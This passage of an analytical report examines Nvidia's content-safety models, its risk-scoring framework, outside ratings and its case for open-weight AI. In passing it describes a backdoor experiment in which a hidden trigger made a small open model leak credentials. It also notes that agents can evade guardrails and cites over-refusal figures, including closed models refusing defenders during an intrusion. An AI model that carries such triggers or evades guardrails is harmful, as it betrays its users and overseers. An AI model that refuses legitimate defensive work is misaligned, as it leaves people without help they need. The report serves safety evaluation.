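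The explanations help show when the model has misread a policy, but an auditor should not treat them as a record of how it decided, because the model learned from explanations that another LLM wrote to justify labels that LLM had already been given. Nvidia warns that accuracy may drop on very specific policies and that the model's output should not be the only basis for a decision.

### An independent comparison

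Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, compared version 3 and the reasoning model with other guard models on nine sets of prompts and five of responses. These are their average F1 scores for text:

| Model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| WildGuard | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Safety Guard 8B v3 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 |
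| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose setting | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict setting | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Nvidia's models score well above Llama Guard 3 but below the best setting of Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba. On responses, both also trail WildGuard, the model Nvidia's jury was chosen to match. The averages include the Aegis 2.0 test set, which should help Nvidia, but the tests are mainly in English, so they don't measure version 3's main strength. Zhu and colleagues were introducing their own guard model, but Qwen3Guard beat that too on text, so there is little sign that they biased the comparison.

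Qwen3Guard's two settings loosely resemble Permissive and Defensive. Switching between them changes its score on prompts by 0.08, more than the gap between most of the models in the table. How a company decides to classify doubtful cases may matter as much as which guard model it chooses.

### Images

Nemotron 3 Content Safety reads a prompt, one optional image and an optional response together. Nvidia trained it on about 86,000 samples, combining real photographs with prompts and responses written by people or LLMs. The model card, *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, reports text scores close to those of version 3, although the new model is half the size. On the multilingual test XSafety, for example, the new model scored 0.73 and version 3 scored 0.67.

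The model is a much less dependable filter for images than for text, and its image results vary much more from test to test. Its F1 score was 0.87 on VLGuard but 0.38 on RTVLM. On MM-SafetyBench, its F1 score was 0.73, but it judged only 56% of prompts correctly.

Nvidia also measured false alarms, using three sets of ordinary images and questions that it assumed were all safe. The model wrongly flagged 0.1% of science diagrams, 2.3% of university-level exam questions and 5.8% of questions about scanned documents. At the 5.8% rate, a company that processes 10,000 harmless documents a day would get 580 false alarms. All these figures are Nvidia's own. Zhu and colleagues compared several guard models on images but did not include this one.

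Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) announced a single model that handles images, many languages, custom policies and optional reasoning. LabIndex, a website that tracks model releases, lists 96.5% accuracy on a multilingual version of the Aegis test in 12 languages, and about 85% on tests with images. The first figure again comes from Nvidia's own test. Neither figure can be compared directly with the earlier models' F1 scores, because accuracy also counts safe items the model correctly labels.

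## How does Nvidia judge risk in its own models and present its safety work?

Nvidia sorts its models into five risk levels and scores individual hazards with a formula. It published the method in a frontier risk document in effect since August 2025, but it has not said what level of risk would make it stop. The company presents its free tools and downloadable models as a contribution to everyone's safety. Critics reply that wider use of AI also sells more of Nvidia's chips.

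### Principles and model cards

The method rests on four principles, which Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI* sets out:

- Privacy: AI should comply with privacy law and meet social norms for personal information.
- Safety and security: it should perform as intended and avoid unintended harm and malicious threats.
- Transparency: developers should explain in non-technical language how a system arrived at its output.
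- Nondiscrimination: developers should minimise bias and give all groups an equal chance to benefit.

Few developers would object to any of these. Transparency is probably the hardest to achieve, since even the explanations from Nvidia's reasoning guard model may not match how it reached its verdicts.

Nvidia records the results of its assessments in model cards, which it publishes with each model to state the model's intended use, data, limits and risks. It also gives other developers free templates and a tool that drafts the cards. In the card for one recent LLM, *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), Nvidia lists the languages and hardware the model supports and recommends it for customisation, including further training and making compressed versions.

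### Five levels of risk

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Nikki Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's first check, made while a model is being designed. Staff rate the model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes its model risk (MR) level.

| Level | Examples of use or capability | Autonomy | Who reviews or approves |
|---|---|---|---|
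| MR1 | Retail; translation | Only answers requests | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Education; text generation | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare; molecule discovery | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document safeguards and results, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defence; biometric identification | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Business unit leader approves a detailed assessment |
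| MR5 | Wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | Independent committee approves a detailed assessment |

If Nvidia changed a model's use from transport to defence, the model would move from MR3 to MR4 and need a business leader's approval. That leader may also be responsible for the product's success, which makes MR4 a weaker check than MR5.

The document's example of an independent committee is Nvidia's own AI Ethics Committee, which is independent of the product team but not of the company. In this document the committee can apparently withhold approval, whereas the sustainability report says only that it "advises".

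It is unclear where a general-purpose LLM belongs on the scale. Text generation is MR2, a "wide variety of distinct capabilities" is MR4 and a wide variety of undefined ones is MR5. Simkin and colleagues do not place Nvidia's Nemotron models on the scale. For a model that writes, codes and uses tools, the choice between "distinct" and "undefined" capabilities could decide whether the committee sees it.

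Restricting a model's use can lower its risk level, though ordinary safeguards do not. If engineers test an MR5 model within defined conditions and then technically prevent its use outside them, it can drop to MR4. This makes sense for a model inside a car, but it is much harder with an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it can remove the restriction.

### What counts as a frontier model

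Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". A model that only equals the best one does not qualify, and the threshold rises whenever a competitor releases a better model. Nvidia could therefore build a model capable of helping with a serious cyberattack and not count it as frontier, as long as another company had a stronger one.

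Nvidia was not developing any frontier models at the time, according to the document, so the document's special measures for them, such as letting only essential staff access the weights, did not apply to anything the company was making. The general method still applied, and a model can reach MR5 through its autonomy without being a frontier model.

A relative definition makes some sense, because a model weaker than those already available may add little danger. But the strongest closed models run behind safeguards that their developers control. A slightly less capable open-weight model could be more useful to an attacker, who can remove its safeguards.

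Nvidia also uses "frontier" more loosely. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA forms Nemotron Coalition to promote open frontier AI research*, the company has brought AI laboratories together to advance "open frontier models". If that phrase means models close to the best, they would not count as frontier under the risk document, and if it means models that overtake the best, the 2025 statement is out of date.

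### Scoring a hazard

The detailed assessment scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Each of the other factors has three possible values, and a higher number is always worse.

| Factor | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
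| Speed of onset | Gradual | Rapid | Instantaneous |
| Detectability | Easy to detect | Hard to detect | Latent |
| Predictability | Localised | Uniform | Random |

A hazard that is highly probable, permanent, rapid, latent and random scores 4 × (2 + 1) × (2 + 2) = 48.

The document's sample is a model that spreads disinformation in response to hostile prompts, with a score of 49. The table of values cannot produce that score, because the highest possible score is 64 and the next highest is 48. A score of 49 would need something like 4 × 3.5 × 3.5, and 3.5 would require a value of 1.5, which is not in the table. The sample may come from an earlier version of the table, or it may be a mistake.

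Three controls then reduce the sample's risk score from 48 to 5. Blocking toxic prompts makes the hazard less likely, limiting the number of requests slows it down, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect. The score can fall that far only if the prompt filter cuts the frequency rating from the highest to the lowest. Results from outside tests of Nvidia's guardrails vary too much for engineers to assume the filter does this. People who run the model themselves can also leave out the filter and the request limit.

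A more serious weakness is that the formula measures severity as duration plus speed of onset, without counting how many people are hurt or how badly. A very improbable hazard that is permanent, instantaneous, latent and random scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A highly probable one that is intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and uniform scores 4 × 2 × 2, which is also 16. The first could be a biological attack and the second a chatbot that often misquotes prices. Simkin and colleagues say that individual scores mean little and are useful for comparing risks, but the formula gets comparisons like this one wrong.

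### Testing, and when to stop

The document lists four hazards that frontier models may present: cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nikki Pope has long been concerned about discrimination. Loss of human control is not on the list, although greater autonomy raises a model's risk level.

Nvidia looks for dangerous capabilities using both public benchmarks and attacks by human experts. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that few benchmarks directly measure frontier risks. A coding benchmark, for instance, would need changes before it could test for malicious code.

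Nvidia also runs garak, an open-source LLM vulnerability scanner that it supports, and gives it the highest priority among its checks before release. Garak tries a collection of known exploits on a model and reports how susceptible the model is. Volunteers add new techniques, and engineers can repeat the scan whenever the model changes. Automated scans cover far more cases than people could, but human testers can look for weaknesses that nobody has catalogued yet. The document lists NeMo Guardrails and the Aegis guard models among the safeguards available for reducing the risks that these tests find.

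Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and that its risk teams have the authority to intervene in development schedules and launches. As a last resort, Nvidia could take a model off the market or delete it. But Simkin and colleagues give no score, test result or capability that would trigger any of these steps. They promised regular updates, but the August 2025 version appears to be the latest.

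### Outside ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared 12 companies' frontier safety documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Nvidia 16%, just below the median of 18%. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

| Area | Nvidia | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 14% | 16% |
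| Analysing and evaluating risks | 11% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 14% | 21% |
| Governance | 23% | 20% |

The standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores are not surprising. Nvidia did better than most on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Stelling and colleagues called Nvidia's formula sophisticated but found no apparent connection to risk scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm might happen. Meta, by contrast, published a scenario for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent. The ratings cover only what companies commit to in writing, so Nvidia's practice could be better or worse.

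The other, older rating covers the voluntary safety commitments that Nvidia made to the White House in 2023 and still cites on its trustworthy AI page. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept these commitments. Nvidia scored 50%, close to the average of 52%. Nvidia and ten other companies scored 0% for protecting unreleased model weights because the researchers found no public evidence of protection, though Nvidia may have had some. The study's evidence ends in December 2024, before the frontier risk document took effect.

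### The case for open weights

In 2026 Nvidia's public statements about safety became largely arguments for open-weight models. On 24 July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an industry letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", signed by 25 companies and organisations. The letter asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. The government was then debating how to respond to popular Chinese open-weight models.

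Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because developers cannot revoke or update the weights after release. Anthropic does agree with Nvidia in opposing a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

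Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that share open security tools. Its main example was a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff needed AI to analyse the attackers' activity, but closed models refused because they could not tell defenders from attackers, so the staff ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. It analysed more than 17,000 actions and helped contain the intrusion.

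Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need capable models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves, and that relying on a few closed suppliers would create single points of failure. Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models or remove their guardrails, but says closed models carry risks too. It wants policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

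The Hugging Face case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders in an emergency. It does not show that every capable model should be open, because suppliers of closed models could give verified security teams a version that refuses less. Patience, Montenegro and Ashley (2026) also object, in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*, that attackers can use the same open models and that most companies' security teams lack the processors and skills to run a powerful one themselves. They add that people who can inspect a model's weights may still be unable to inspect its training data.

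The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, says open-weight models support research, let a wider range of people test them and reduce market concentration. It also warns that they can spread harmful capabilities irreversibly, and that people can remove their safeguards quickly and cheaply. Nvidia's reply that closed models are also risky does not address irreversibility.

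### Guidance with Microsoft

Nvidia was more direct about these problems in October, in guidance it wrote with Microsoft for companies that use open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced the guidance for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that it covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias.

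The guidance warns that a supplier can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere once other organisations hold the weights. Fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its protections without noticeably reducing its performance. Nvidia's model card recommends Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for both, so customers who fine-tune or compress it should test its safety again.

Companies should check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature lets them confirm that their file matches the one the developer published. Without one, they should record the model's integrity as an open risk. Behavioural tests cannot replace this check, because a tampered model may act normally until it meets a particular trigger. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide such a trigger in a small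 open model. The trigger made the model leak a project's login credentials.

This advice is useful, but it also gives Nvidia's customers a lot of work. It fits Cohen's view that companies are responsible for their "digital employees".

### Scale AI's tests of Nemotron

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) suggests how much safety work a Nemotron model may still need. Scale AI, an Nvidia partner that sells data and training services, used the October guidance to choose four risks, and then trained Nemotron models to handle them better.

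One was profiling, in which a model sorts people by traits it has guessed, such as religion or national origin. An employer may reasonably ask a model to rank job candidates by interview score, but not to flag those who are probably foreign-born. Scale AI wrote 260 improper requests and paired each with a lawful version of the same task. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined only 8% of the improper requests before the extra training and 59% after it. It completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both times, so the training did not make it refuse lawful requests more often. In two areas left out of the training, tenant screening and enforcement, it declined 54% of the improper requests.

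The first figure is poor for a company with a nondiscrimination principle. Even the trained model failed to decline about two in five improper requests on the first try. Scale AI designed both the training and the test, so an outside test might show a smaller improvement. The training cost about $186 in computing time, which suggests Nvidia could afford to do much more of it before release. The low cost also helps people who want to remove safeguards.

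Another test covered dangerous requests, such as help with planning an attack. Extra training lowered Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's risk score from 25.8 to 15.3 when the model reasoned before responding. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. With reasoning turned off, the training lowered the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, so customers who turn reasoning off to save time still get a much less safe model.

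### Huang and Pope Leo XIV

When Nvidia released its agent safety platform in September, it argued that guardrails inside an application are not enough because agents can get around them (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*).

Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang responds to Pope Leo's AI safety criticism* that Pope Leo XIV was sceptical of the company's announcement on guardrails because Huang had argued for no limits and no government regulation. At a press conference in late September, the Pope said that fears of AI destroying the world were not "fake news". In early October Huang told CBS News that he agreed with President Trump that safety concerns were overblown.

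Huang replied to the criticism on 14 October, telling Fortune that Pope Leo XIV was "asking all the right questions" and that few companies were doing as much as Nvidia to advance safety across the industry. He cited Nvidia's open-source tools and its work on audits, governance and standards. He said engineers should deal with incidents that have happened, whereas people can always talk about hypothetical ones.

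Nvidia's written position is less absolute than the one Pope Leo XIV attributed to Huang, since the alliance's announcement calls for "clear rules against malicious misuse". But Huang's emphasis on past incidents conflicts with Nvidia's own risk document, in which Simkin and colleagues say that the company must consider "speculative risks" from frontier models. A company that prepared only for the kinds of incidents that had already happened would be unprepared for the first AI-assisted biological attack.

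The tools are useful regardless of Huang's opinions or Nvidia's motives, because they are free and open for outside researchers to test and small companies to use. Nvidia's commercial interest is still relevant to its policy advice. Axios notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Patience and colleagues add that the alliance gives the company influence over how the industry tests and audits agents, but they say this stake does not make the security argument wrong.

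Most of this work serves both Nvidia's interests and its customers' safety. Guardrails make companies more willing to use AI, and each extra check needs more processing. The two goals would conflict if Nvidia had to withhold a capable model or support limits that reduced chip sales. Its risk document explains who would approve the riskiest models, but not what would lead them to refuse.
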